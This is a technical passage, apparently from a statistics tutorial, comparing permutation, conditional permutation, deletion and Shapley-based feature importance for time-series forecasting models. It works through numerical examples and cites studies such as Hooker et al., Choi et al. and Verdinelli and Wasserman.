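In forecasting, $x^j$ is a window of readings, and shuffling the readings individually destroys the hour-to-hour pattern of the series. Suppose a temperature-like series has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 between consecutive hours, so its hourly changes have a variance of 0.1. If a model uses the latest hourly change with a coefficient of 1, shuffling individual hours raises the variance of the changes to 2 and increases the squared error by 2.1. Shuffling whole windows preserves the small, realistic changes within each window, and the squared error increases by only 0.2.

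Shuffling single hours can also understate a variable's importance. In a model that uses the average of the last 24 readings, this average has a variance of 0.69. Shuffling the hours reduces the variance to 0.04, so the error rises by 0.73, whereas swapping whole windows would raise the error by 1.38. Shuffling single hours therefore exaggerates reliance on short-term changes and understates reliance on slow ones.

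*Short-Term Solar Proton Event Prediction with Energetic Electrons* (2026) swaps whole windows for this reason. Each test sample receives the full time series of another randomly chosen sample, in every channel of the group under study, and the other channels stay the same. (A channel is one of the series in a dataset.) For a forecaster the procedure is:

1. Train the model once and record its error over a later test period.
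2. Pair each forecast origin with a donor origin elsewhere in the test period.
3. Replace variable $j$'s whole window, including any future values the model receives and everything computed from the series, with the donor's window.
4. Forecast with the unchanged model, using the original outcomes, and record the error.
5. Repeat with several pairings, average the errors, and subtract the error from step 1.

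Scoring ten covariates with 16 pairings takes 160 extra passes through the test data and no extra training.

A donor window from an hour earlier is almost the same as the original, so donors should come from further away. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) shifts the samples circularly by at least an eighth of the evaluation set. It uses the same 16 shifts for every variable, so that differences between variables don't come from different donors. With hourly forecast origins, the shift should also be a whole number of days, so that the model doesn't receive, for example, temperatures that peak at midnight.

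Random-forest software usually computes permutation importance on out-of-bag samples, the rows that a given tree did not train on. In a time series, these rows sit between training rows, which causes the same leak as shuffled cross-validation. A forecaster should compute the score on a later period instead.

### Twice the variance of the variable's own term

Some models add up a separate term for each variable, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. Gregorutti and colleagues proved that under squared error the ideal permutation importance is then

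$$\text{perm}_j = 2\,\text{Var}\big[f_j(x_j)\big].$$

Shuffling changes the forecast by $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x_j')$, where $x_j'$ is the shuffled value. The two terms are independent and have the same variance, so their average squared difference is twice that variance. The model's original error is unrelated to this difference, so shuffling raises the mean squared error by exactly twice the variance of $f_j(x_j)$.

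Permuting a column removes the correct value and substitutes a wrong one, and each accounts for half of the rise in error. Replacing the column with its average only removes the correct value, so it gives half the score. In the running example, the permutation scores are 2 for $x_1$, 1.28 for $x_2$ and 0.5 for $x_3$. This puts $x_3$ last, although it was first in the one-shot ranking. Dropping $x_3$ on this evidence would raise the error by 0.25 after retraining, four times as much as dropping $x_2$.

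The formula contains no correlation between inputs, but correlation still affects the score through the coefficients that the model learns. Gregorutti and colleagues take two inputs that each have a correlation $\tau$ with the target and a correlation $c$ with each other, all normally distributed with variance 1. Each coefficient is $\tau/(1+c)$, so each score is

$$2\left(\frac{\tau}{1+c}\right)^2.$$

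With $\tau = 0.7$ and $c = 0.9$, each of the two inputs has a score of 0.27. An independent third input whose correlation with the target is 0.5 has a score of 0.5 and ranks above both. With ten correlated inputs instead of two, each coefficient is $\tau/(1+9c)$ and each score is 0.012. In a model that uses data from ten neighbouring weather stations, every station can therefore look unimportant under permutation as well as under deletion.

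### Forecasts for inputs that never occur

Shuffling a correlated variable, like computing the decorrelated score, pairs its values with values of the other inputs from different times, which creates combinations that practically never occur. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) object in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* that the permutation score then depends on forecasts in regions where the model had little or no training data.

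Accuracy on real data hardly limits what a model does there. Suppose training produced the correct forecast plus a small bend,

$$\hat y = x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.3\big[(x_1-x_2)^2 - 0.1\big].$$

Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in real data, the bend raises the test error from 1 to only 1.002. Shuffling $x_1$ often creates a large gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the bend then dominates many forecasts. The bend therefore raises the permutation score of $x_1$ from 2 to 3.04, although the models with and without it are practically indistinguishable in use.

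Hooker and colleagues simulated ten inputs with values between 0 and 1 and a target that was a weighted sum of them plus slight noise. The first five inputs had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the last four had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the inputs were independent, the first five correctly received about the same permutation score. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks, but not linear models, gave those two higher scores than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although the coefficients had not changed.

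Random forests and neural networks went wrong for different reasons. When two inputs are correlated, a decision tree can split on either one, so a forest learns to use $x_2$ even where only $x_1$ affects the target. Shuffling $x_2$ then changes the forecasts. The problem with neural networks was variability. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on data of this kind, and the networks' predictions differed widely for input combinations far from the training data.

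They then computed scores in ways that avoid such combinations:

- deleting the variable and retraining
- shuffling the variable and retraining
- replacing its values with plausible ones given the other inputs, with or without retraining

On ten simulated datasets of 200 observations each, all of these methods ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, for forests, networks and linear models. They also all gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower scores when the two became correlated, whereas plain shuffling raised or preserved those scores.

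The disagreement also appeared in real hourly bicycle rental data, where a random forest predicted the number of rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values without retraining the forest, and low when they retrained after shuffling. They warn that someone choosing features by the score without retraining might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

Extrapolation distorts the scores of some models more than others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-input simulation with 2,000 observations. This time the neural network explained about 99 per cent of the variance. Its scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ stayed close to their values for independent inputs, and only the forest's scores rose.

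Their most extreme case is a linear regression with products of inputs, fitted to Boston house prices, which explained 92 per cent of the variance on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices (84). Shuffling it in a way that kept it consistent with the other inputs raised the error by 0.72. A random forest on the same data was much less affected, because its forecasts are averages of training outcomes and can't leave their range, while products of inputs can grow without limit.

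### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation replaces $x_j$ with a random value that is plausible given the other inputs. In the running example, the analyst predicts $x_1$ as $0.95x_2$, shuffles the remainders $x_1 - 0.95x_2$ across samples, and adds them back to the predictions, so the new $x_1$ is as close to $x_2$ as the old one was.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
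| Deletion and retraining | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.25 |
| Permutation | 2 | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| Shuffling and then retraining | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.25 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.195 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The conditional scores are exactly twice the deletion scores, so they give the same ranking. The factor of two also holds in nonlinear models for the best possible forecasts under squared error. In the earlier example of $y = x^2$ plus noise, the deletion score is 2, the ghost score is 3, and the conditional permutation score is 4.

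Adding back shuffled remainders can still produce impossible values, such as negative sunshine on a cloudy day. Borgonovo and colleagues prevent this by working with ranks:

1. Convert each variable to a normal scale, so that its lowest value becomes the lowest normal value, and so on.
2. Predict variable $j$ from the others on that scale.
3. Shuffle the remainders and add them back.
4. Convert the result to the original scale.

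The new values stay within the observed range. If the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution after step 1, the new samples have the same distribution as the real ones. In the rerun simulation, the correct conditional score of $x_1$ fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with $x_2$ rose from 0 to 0.9. With conditional permutation, the linear model and the neural network came close to these scores, while the forest's scores varied more.

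In forecasting, the variable is a whole window of values, so the model in step 2 has to predict the whole window and the analyst has to move the remainders as a block. A simpler approximation is to use replacement windows only from the same time of day and a similar date. This keeps temperature's score from including credit for following the calendar, but a single test year has few replacement windows for each date, and they are close together in time.

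*Semi-knockoffs* turns conditional replacement into a significance test that works with any trained model. For each sample, it builds two substitutes for $x_j$. The first is a prediction from the other inputs plus a shuffled residual, and the second is built the same way except that its prediction also uses the outcome $y$. If $x_j$ adds no information about $y$ beyond the other inputs, knowing $y$ doesn't help predict $x_j$, so the two substitutes have the same distribution and either is equally likely to give the larger loss. If $x_j$ does matter, the substitute built with $y$ should give smaller losses. A Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks instead of averages, then checks whether the loss differences tend to favor one substitute.

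In the running example, the substitute for $x_1$ built without $y$ gives an error of 1.195. The substitute built with $y$ gives an error of exactly 1, because it has the same relationship to the other inputs and the outcome as the real $x_1$. The expected difference is again 0.195.

The test doesn't need separate training and test data, which helps with short samples. In simulations with 300 observations and 50 inputs, it found more of the relevant inputs than tests that split the data. One deletion test that relied on extra splitting also produced too many false positives. But the guarantee assumes independent samples and accurate predictions of $x_j$. A forecaster could get closer to independence by using one loss per day, as in the Diebold-Mariano test.

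### When a fixed-model score answers the question

Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, defends plain permutation. He distinguishes between a variable's importance in the true process, how replaceable it is in a given type of model, and how much a particular fitted model relies on it. Deletion measures replaceability. A fixed model can't replace a missing input with another one, so he argues that a measure of its reliance should ignore correlation between inputs, and that permutation is wrongly criticized for doing so.

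Permutation importance suits an operator checking a deployed model. In the thermometer example, the model relies entirely on A. If a fault sends A's readings from the wrong day, the forecasts will be bad, even if B would have been a good replacement after retraining. Permutation importance measures nearly this damage, whereas a deletion score near zero would be falsely reassuring.

The defence is less convincing against the extrapolation objection. In the model with the small bend, about a third of $x_1$'s score came from behaviour that has almost no effect on real forecasts. That behaviour matters if faults, such as a stuck or mislabelled sensor, can produce the inputs that trigger it. Otherwise, conditional permutation is more suitable because it measures reliance on the input combinations that the model will actually receive.

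Dorador also proposes replacing the repeated random shuffles with a single fixed one. It sorts the values and moves each by half the length of the list, so that every value changes as much in rank as possible and the result doesn't depend on a random seed. He measures the change in the forecasts instead of the rise in error, since shuffling can improve a weak model and give a negative score. Whole windows have no natural order to sort by. The nearest equivalent is shifting the samples by half the test period, but with one test year that swaps January's temperatures with July's and makes the extrapolation as severe as possible.

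### Channels that are related, useful and used

Choi and colleagues compared several notions of importance on the same forecasting data. For a target series and another series that might help to predict it, called a source, they measured:

- **Relatedness:** the absolute correlation between the source now and the target $h$ steps later.
- **Usefulness:** the percentage fall in error when a simple linear model of the target's own past also receives the source. Because it adds a source to a baseline, this is a leave-one-in score.
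- **Reliance:** the percentage rise in a trained neural network's error when the source's whole history comes from another sample, averaged over several donors. This is permutation importance with window swapping.

The data came from nine standard benchmarks covering road traffic, electricity use, solar power, weather and electricity transformers, with 7 to 883 series each. Every forecast used the previous 96 time steps.

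The sources most related to a target depended on how far ahead the forecast was. In one traffic dataset, the ten sources most correlated with a target one step ahead barely overlapped with the ten most correlated 48 steps ahead. Choosing sources separately for each prediction length, rather than using one set for all, reduced the linear model's error in 21 of 32 cases, by 5.2 per cent on average. The gain varied with the sample of target series and the number of candidate sources, and in some cases the error increased instead.

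These choices did not carry over to a neural forecaster. Choi and colleagues restricted the last layer of iTransformer, a network that exchanges information between series, to the chosen sources. Choosing them separately for each prediction length helped in only 11 of 20 cases, by 0.2 per cent on average. The size of the gain in the linear model barely predicted the gain in the network.

They then compared the source rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Across 55 combinations of target and forecasting task, the median correlation with iTransformer's reliance was −0.125 for usefulness and 0.022 for relatedness.

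Part of this disagreement could be noise, because these reliance scores used only the error at the last forecast step, which was unstable. But a steadier version, averaged over 16 donors and the whole forecast, gave a median of −0.354 across 19 targets. The disagreement also remained when one fixed network was tested at four forecast horizons.

The neural networks' rankings did not agree with one another either. On those 19 targets, the median rank correlation was −0.091 between iTransformer and TimesNet, −0.009 between iTransformer and TimeMixer, and 0.103 between TimesNet and TimeMixer. All three networks received the same sources, test windows and donors. To check whether the disagreement was random variation, Choi and colleagues split the 16 donors into two halves and compared each network's rankings from the two halves.

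| Dataset | iTransformer | TimesNet | TimeMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Solar | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Electricity transformer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Each network's ranking was mostly reproducible, so the differences between networks are real, though iTransformer's electricity ranking is less certain. The rankings were less stable over time. When Choi and colleagues split the electricity test period into four consecutive blocks, iTransformer's rankings were almost unrelated from one block to another, and so were TimesNet's. A reliance ranking from one period may therefore not hold in the next.

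Single-series scores can also be misleading on the electricity data. Replacing the histories of all 320 other series at once raised iTransformer's error at the last of 192 steps by 53 per cent, while replacing one series at a time raised it by an average of 0.029 per cent. Even if all 320 had that average effect, the total would be only 9 per cent.

The formula for additive models explains how this can happen. Suppose a forecast is the average of 320 identical series. Shuffling one changes only a 320th of the forecast. Because the error is squared, its score is about a 100,000th of the score for shuffling all the series together, so the network can use the group heavily without depending on any one member. In the running example, shuffling $x_1$ and $x_2$ together gives 6.32, while their separate scores add up to 3.28.

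Some of the 53 per cent may come from extrapolation. The replacement series all came from the same donor, so they were still consistent with one another, but they no longer matched the target's own history. For TimeMixer, replacing the other solar series raised the median error more than tenfold. Choi and colleagues take this increase only as evidence that the network uses the other series, not as a measure of how important those series are.

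The study never retrains a network without a source, so it doesn't compare permutation with deletion. Leave-one-in scores and reliance needn't disagree by definition, since both rank $x_1$ first, $x_2$ second and $x_3$ third in the running example. Their disagreement in the real data probably comes largely from the models, because the linear model used only four summary numbers per series, while the networks could combine hundreds of overlapping series in many ways. A forecaster who ranks inputs by one network's reliance therefore can't assume that a different network, or the same one after retraining, would rank them similarly.

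Information from other series still helped when a model could learn how to use it. The researchers froze a network that forecasts each series from its own past and trained a small, bounded correction based on the other series. The most cautious version of the correction lowered the error in 12 of 16 cases, by 0.4 per cent on average.

### What a negative score means in AutoGluon

The documentation for *TimeSeriesPredictor.feature_importance*, a function in the open-source forecasting library AutoGluon, says that a feature with a negative permutation score is "likely harmful to the final model" and that a model retrained without it should forecast better.

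When a variable is independent of the other inputs, a negative permutation score implies a negative deletion score, but the reverse need not hold. Suppose the model in the running example learned a coefficient $b$ for $x_3$, while the true coefficient in the test period is $\beta$. The permutation score is $2\beta b$ and the deletion score is $2\beta b - b^2$, which can be negative even when $2\beta b$ is positive.

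| Learned coefficient | Coefficient in the test period | Permutation score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.45 |

However, permutation importance misses much of the harm a variable does. When the variable has become useless, its real values add as much error to the forecasts as its shuffled ones, so the score is 0, even though retraining without it would lower the error by 0.25. A positive score also doesn't prove that the variable helps, as the second row shows.

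The documentation's advice can be wrong when inputs are correlated. Suppose the model learned the correct equation, $x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.5x_3$, but in the test period the coefficient of $x_2$ changes to −0.4 while the coefficient of $x_1$ stays at 1. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together, the forecasts now swing too far. Shuffling $x_1$ removes part of the excess swing and lowers the error from 2.44 to 2.16, so $x_1$ gets a score of −0.28. But a model retrained on the same training data without $x_1$ would shift its weight onto $x_2$, whose effect has changed, and the error would rise to 2.54 despite $x_1$'s negative score.

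AutoGluon's method of computing the score adds further doubt. By default it shuffles values across series and time steps instead of swapping whole windows, which breaks up the dynamics of each series. It also measures the error only on the last forecast window of each series, for a sample of 50 series. A retailer with thousands of products gets a reasonable sample, but a grid operator with one demand series gets a score from a single forecast origin. Neither the default five shuffles nor the reported confidence band adds any test days.

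A forecaster who sees a negative score can check it by retraining once without that variable and comparing the errors over many forecast origins in the validation period.

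## How Shapley values and other attribution methods differ

Deletion importance removes one variable and permutation importance shuffles it, while all the others stay in the model. A Shapley value instead averages a variable's contribution over every combination of the other variables, including combinations that leave out its close substitutes. Analysts apply Shapley values in several ways, and the most popular one doesn't measure forecast accuracy.

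### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In forecasting, the players can be the variables, and the payoff $v(S)$ can be the fall in mean squared error when a model uses the set of variables $S$ instead of always predicting the average. An analyst adds the variables one at a time in some order, refits the model at each step, and credits each variable with the fall in error when it is added. A variable's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

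Three variables can be added in six orders. In the running example, $x_3$ always receives a credit of 0.25 because it is independent of the others, and the credits of $x_1$ and $x_2$ depend only on which of them is added first.

| Orders | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with $x_1$ before $x_2$ | 3.0976 | 0.0624 | 0.25 | 3.41 |
| Three with $x_2$ before $x_1$ | 0.0975 | 3.0625 | 0.25 | 3.41 |
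| Shapley value | 1.598 | 1.562 | 0.25 | 3.41 |

The credits in the top row are the losses from removing $x_2$, then $x_3$, then $x_1$ in recursive elimination. Recursive elimination follows one order, determined by the data, while the Shapley value averages over all orders. The credits in any order add up to the variance that the full model explains, so the Shapley values do too.

Verdinelli and Wasserman write the average as a sum over sets of variables. With $d$ variables in total,

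$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every set that doesn't contain $j$, and $|S|$ is its size. The term in square brackets is the leave-one-variable-out score of $j$ in a model that uses only $j$ and the variables in $S$. With squared error and refitted models, the Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of deletion scores over all the submodels. The weights give each submodel size the same total, $1/d$. The ordinary deletion score, from the full model, counts for a third of the Shapley value with three variables and for a tenth with ten.

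These figures match the disentangled importance of Du and colleagues, described in the section on correlated inputs. The two formulas agree when a linear model has only two correlated inputs, both normally distributed, but they generally differ when more inputs are correlated.

The two variables with the highest Shapley values are $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together give an error of 1.25, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ give 1.06. Recomputing the values after each removal doesn't help, because $x_3$ has the lowest initial value and is removed first.

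### Dividing a prediction or dividing the error

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a single prediction among the inputs. In a linear model with the usual settings, each variable's SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from its average. If the inputs in the running example are $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1.5$ and $x_3 = -1$, the forecast is 2.7 and the SHAP values are 2, 1.2 and −0.5. These add up to the difference between this forecast and the average forecast of 0. The calculation doesn't use the actual outcome, so the SHAP values would stay the same even if $y$ turned out to be −3 and the forecast were very wrong.

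Analysts usually rank variables by averaging their absolute SHAP values over many forecasts. This gives 0.80 for $x_1$, 0.64 for $x_2$ and 0.40 for $x_3$, in proportion to the coefficients.

SAGE, which Ian Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides the model's accuracy among the variables instead. It also keeps the trained model fixed and hides a variable by averaging the model's forecasts over possible values of that variable. It then measures the error of the averaged forecast.

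The result depends on which values count as possible. If they are plausible given the visible variables, and the model makes the best possible forecasts, the averaged forecast is also the best possible forecast from the visible variables. SAGE then gives the same values as refitting every submodel. The common shortcut draws the hidden values without regard to the visible ones. In a linear model this amounts to filling in the variable's average, and the value of $x_1$ becomes

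$$\beta_1^2+\rho\,\beta_1\beta_2 = 1 + 0.95\times 0.8 = 1.76.$$

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and refitting | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Shapley value of the error, every submodel refitted | 1.598 | 1.562 | 0.25 | 3.41 |
| Shapley value of the error, fixed model, averages filled in | 1.76 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 3.41 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 | – |

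Dividing a prediction among the variables differs most clearly from dividing the error when a relationship the model learned no longer holds. In the earlier case, the model learned a coefficient of 0.5 for $x_3$, but $x_3$ has no effect in the test period. The average absolute SHAP value of $x_3$ is still 0.40 because the model uses it. Its Shapley value for the error is −0.25, the same as its deletion score, and is negative because the forecasts would be better without it. A SHAP ranking describes what moves the forecasts, so it can put a harmful variable near the top.

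### The number of models

Exact Shapley values with refitting require a model for every non-empty set of variables, or 1,023 models for ten variables. With monthly retraining over a test year and five seeds, that is 61,380 training runs, compared with 660 for deletion scores and 3,300 for recursive elimination.

Some pretrained forecasters reduce this computation, because withholding a variable from them is equivalent to refitting without it. An analyst could use the 128 input combinations that Hertel and colleagues ran to compute exact Shapley values for the error, as well as for the forecasts, by scoring each combination's forecasts against the actual load.

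For other models, analysts usually sample submodels or orders at random. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that accurate estimates require the number of sampled submodels to grow in proportion to the number of observations, which can mean thousands of refits. Too few samples can change the ranking. In the running example, the credit of $x_1$ is either 3.10 or 0.10, depending on the order. An analyst who drew ten random orders would rank $x_2$ above $x_1$ nearly four times in ten. Pairing each random order with its reverse would remove the problem here, because $x_1$ joins before $x_2$ in one and after it in the other.

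Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for whether the top-ranked features are stable under random sampling of feature orders. A ranking that passes could still change with a different test year, because sampling orders doesn't capture differences between years.

### Verdinelli and Wasserman's four cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated and expensive than deletion scores and add little to them. They especially dispute the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated inputs. Their main example is a target

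$$y=\beta x_1+\gamma x_2+\dots+\gamma x_d+\text{noise},$$

in which every input has variance 1 and the analyst wants to know the importance of $x_1$.

| Case | Inputs that affect $y$ | Relationship between inputs | Deletion score of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only $x_1$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | Only $x_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | All except $x_1$ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
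| 4 | All except $x_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

Both measures are right in cases 1 and 3. In case 2 the deletion score is zero, and the Shapley value is close to zero when there are many copies, so a user could conclude from either that $x_1$ doesn't matter. In case 4 the Shapley value can be large although $x_1$ has no effect of its own.

The last entry in the table corrects the published figure of $\gamma^2d^2$. When all the inputs are identical, the $d-1$ inputs that affect $y$ together contribute $\gamma(d-1)$ times their common value, and this contribution has variance $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. The Shapley values must add up to that variance, and identical inputs must get equal shares, so each receives $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$. With five inputs and $\gamma=1$, the total is 16 and each share is 3.2, whereas the published formula would give $x_1$ alone 25. A more general formula in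 the same paper also leads to the corrected value. The paper's point still holds, because $x_1$ gets as much credit as the inputs that affect $y$.

Cases 2 and 4 are less damaging to Shapley values than they look. When all the inputs are identical, no data could show which one has the coefficient, so equal shares are a reasonable answer. The objection is stronger when inputs are only nearly identical. Suppose $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, and $x_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. With enough data, we could tell that the coefficient of $x_2$ is zero, and its deletion score is zero, but the Shapley values are still 0.51 for $x_1$ and 0.49 for $x_2$.

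Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the axioms that make the Shapley value attractive. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the total payoff.
- **Symmetry:** variables that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a variable that never contributes gets zero.
- **Linearity:** when two payoffs are added together, their Shapley values add too.

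These properties suit players sharing a prize. But most submodels forecast badly, and Verdinelli and Wasserman question why a variable's contribution to a bad model should affect its importance. They also see no reason why importance should add up when variables interact, and they find Shapley values hard to interpret. A deletion score of 7.2 means that the error rises by 7.2 without the variable, while a Shapley value of 7.2 has no such direct meaning.

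Adding a duplicate input changes the Shapley values of the other inputs, even though it doesn't change the best possible forecast. If the operator in the running example added an exact copy of $x_1$, the value of $x_2$ would fall from 1.56 to 1.06, but $x_1$ and its copy would each have a value of 1.05, so $x_2$ would move from second place to first.

Verdinelli and Wasserman see a benefit in exploring submodels, and they sketch a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to submodels that are accurate and whose variables are nearly independent of the variable being scored. In two simulated examples, it came closer than the deletion score to the importance the variable would have if it were independent of the other inputs. But suitable submodels may not exist. In the running example, the only submodels whose other variables are independent of $x_1$ leave out $x_2$, and those submodels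 attribute the effect of $x_2$ to $x_1$.

### The case for sharing credit

Other statisticians see credit sharing as the main advantage of Shapley values. Brian Williamson and Jean Feng, whom Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, point out that when two nearly identical variables both predict the target, earlier measures give both zero, while Shapley values give both the same positive value. Bertrand Iooss and Clémentine Prieur also welcome the way Shapley values divide the joint contribution of correlated inputs among them.

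The two thermometers both have deletion scores near zero, but an operator who cancelled both for that reason would lose all the temperature data. Shapley values would give each thermometer about half of temperature's value, so the operator could see that the information matters. Shapley values are also convenient for explaining to a manager how much of a model's accuracy comes from weather, the calendar and past demand, because the shares add up to the total.

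Shapley values can also be nonzero for variables that the simpler scores miss. In the earlier example, where the target was $uv+0.5w$ plus noise and the inputs included a second copy of $u$, $u$ scored zero both when added to an empty model and when deleted from the full one. Its Shapley value is 1/6, because $u$ lowers the error by 1 in any order where it is added after $v$ and before its copy. The copy also gets 1/6, and $v$ gets 2/3.

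Deletion scores can also sum to more than the variance the model explains when variables interact. Without the copy, $u$ and $v$ score 1 each and $w$ scores 0.25, a total of 2.25, but the model explains a variance of only 1.25. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25.

A forecaster choosing which series to drop needs to know what the error would be without them, and a Shapley value doesn't give that number. Shapley values are better for describing where the predictive information lies. This can often be described with group deletion too, using far fewer models, if the analyst knows which variables belong together.

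### Contributions to out-of-sample loss

*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method of dividing the error to forecasting. Its performance-based Shapley value measures how much each predictor contributed to the out-of-sample loss of a series of past forecasts. It applies to any loss function and any type of model, and the contributions decompose the loss exactly. In the running example with a fixed model, the error is 4.41 with no predictors, and the contributions of −1.76, −1.40 and −0.25 reduce it to 1.

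A forecaster who retrains every month has a different fitted model for each forecast. The method uses the whole sequence of models as they are, without retraining them on fewer predictors. It therefore shows which predictors helped or hurt the forecasts the models made, while a deletion score estimates how the forecasts would have changed if the models had been trained without a predictor.

Borup and colleagues compare these contributions with a Shapley measure of each predictor's importance to the predictions on the training data, and propose a "model accordance score" for how well the two rankings agree. They found important discrepancies between the two when forecasting US inflation. In simulations, they examined overfitting, structural breaks and changes in the predictors' volatility as possible causes.

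To illustrate the last of these with the running example, suppose $x_3$ has a standard deviation of 1 in the training period and 3 in the test period. Its average absolute SHAP value on the training data is 0.40, the lowest of the three, but including $x_3$ lowers the test error by $0.25\times 9 = 2.25$, more than either of the others. Energy prices, for example, can vary little throughout years of training data and then become the main source of error in a crisis.

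### Real-time and revised inflation data

Importance scores can also use information that a forecaster didn't have because agencies revise official statistics after first publishing them, sometimes for years. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested how much this affects models of US inflation. They trained one set of models on the figures available at the time and another on the final figures, using the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's ALFRED archive, which records every published version of each series.

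One study forecast consumer price index (CPI) inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead from nine predictors, retraining every month. One predictor was inflation in the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. For a random forest at the 3-month horizon, the study computed SHAP values for each of 208 forecasts, using the model available at that forecast origin.

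| | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value, CPI inflation | 0.834 (rank 1) | 0.223 (rank 2) |
| Average absolute SHAP value, payroll growth | 0.332 (rank 2) | 0.214 (rank 3) |
| Average absolute SHAP value, PCE inflation | 0.039 (rank 6) | 0.778 (rank 1) |
| Root mean squared error of the forecasts | 0.917 | 0.896 |

The importance of PCE inflation rose twentyfold with revised data, while the forecasts became only about 2 per cent more accurate, a difference that was not significant in a Diebold-Mariano test. CPI and PCE inflation usually move together, so the forest could use either. Deleting PCE inflation and refitting would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly with either version of the data, so the deletion score would not have changed so much.

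Agyekum and Obese attribute the swing to the size of the revisions. The gap between the first and final figures had a standard deviation of 3.18 percentage points for yearly PCE inflation and 0.10 for CPI inflation, so the real-time forest learned to give the PCE figures less weight.

That explanation needs checking, because the largest PCE revision is 11 percentage points, more than the highest inflation rate in the evaluation period. Statisticians periodically change the reference year in which the PCE index equals 100. If the index was 110 a year ago under the old reference year and is 102 now under the new one, dividing the second figure by the first gives a false 7 per cent fall in prices. Such jumps probably account for most of the measured revisions. If the forest's real-time inputs also contained them, the forest did not use PCE inflation because of a data-processing fault, and the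 twentyfold swing shows little about the effect of genuine revisions.

The forest was also less accurate than a forecast of no change in inflation, which had an error of 0.81. Its SHAP values therefore describe a model that a forecaster would have little reason to use at this horizon.

The study also compared these scores with SHAP values from a single forest, computed on the same full sample used to train it. With real-time data, the unemployment rate scored 0.025 with the single forest and 0.107 when each forecast used only the model available at the time.

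### Scoring individual readings

The players in the calculation don't have to be whole variables. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, treat every single reading in the input window as a player, so that the result shows when a variable matters as well as how much. They also compute a separate score for each step of the forecast. With 14 weather series and a 24-hour window, there are 336 readings and $2^{336}$ possible sets, so they estimate the values by sampling:

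1. Train the forecaster once, then replace every reading in the window with its series' average from the training data.
2. Restore the readings one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the fall in squared error.
3. Do the same in the reverse order, and average the two credits for each reading.
4. Repeat with further random orders and average the results.

For a linear forecaster, averaging a variable's contributions over one order and its reverse gives its exact Shapley value. In the running example, restoring $x_1$ first lowers the error by 2.52 and restoring it last lowers it by 1, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.76. Two orders are enough because the squared error of a linear model is a sum of terms that each involve at most two variables, and each variable in a pair is restored before the other in one of the two orders.

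In simulations, the method located the informative part of the window to within about an hour. On real weather, electricity transformer and exchange rate data, most of the profiles over time were nearly flat.

**Redundant inputs.** Zhao and colleagues also built a dataset in which two variables were equally noisy copies of one signal. When their correlation was 0.98, masking readings one at a time gave the pair about 50 per cent of the value it had when both were masked together, while TempShap gave it about 104 per cent. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the two methods was within the noise.

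The 50 per cent figure arises because the error is squared. If a fixed model uses two copies of a variable with the same coefficient $b$, masking one raises the error by $b^2$ and masking both raises it by $(2b)^2=4b^2$, so the separate scores add up to half the joint effect. In the running example, the separate scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 52 per cent of their joint value with masking and 5 per cent with deletion and refitting.

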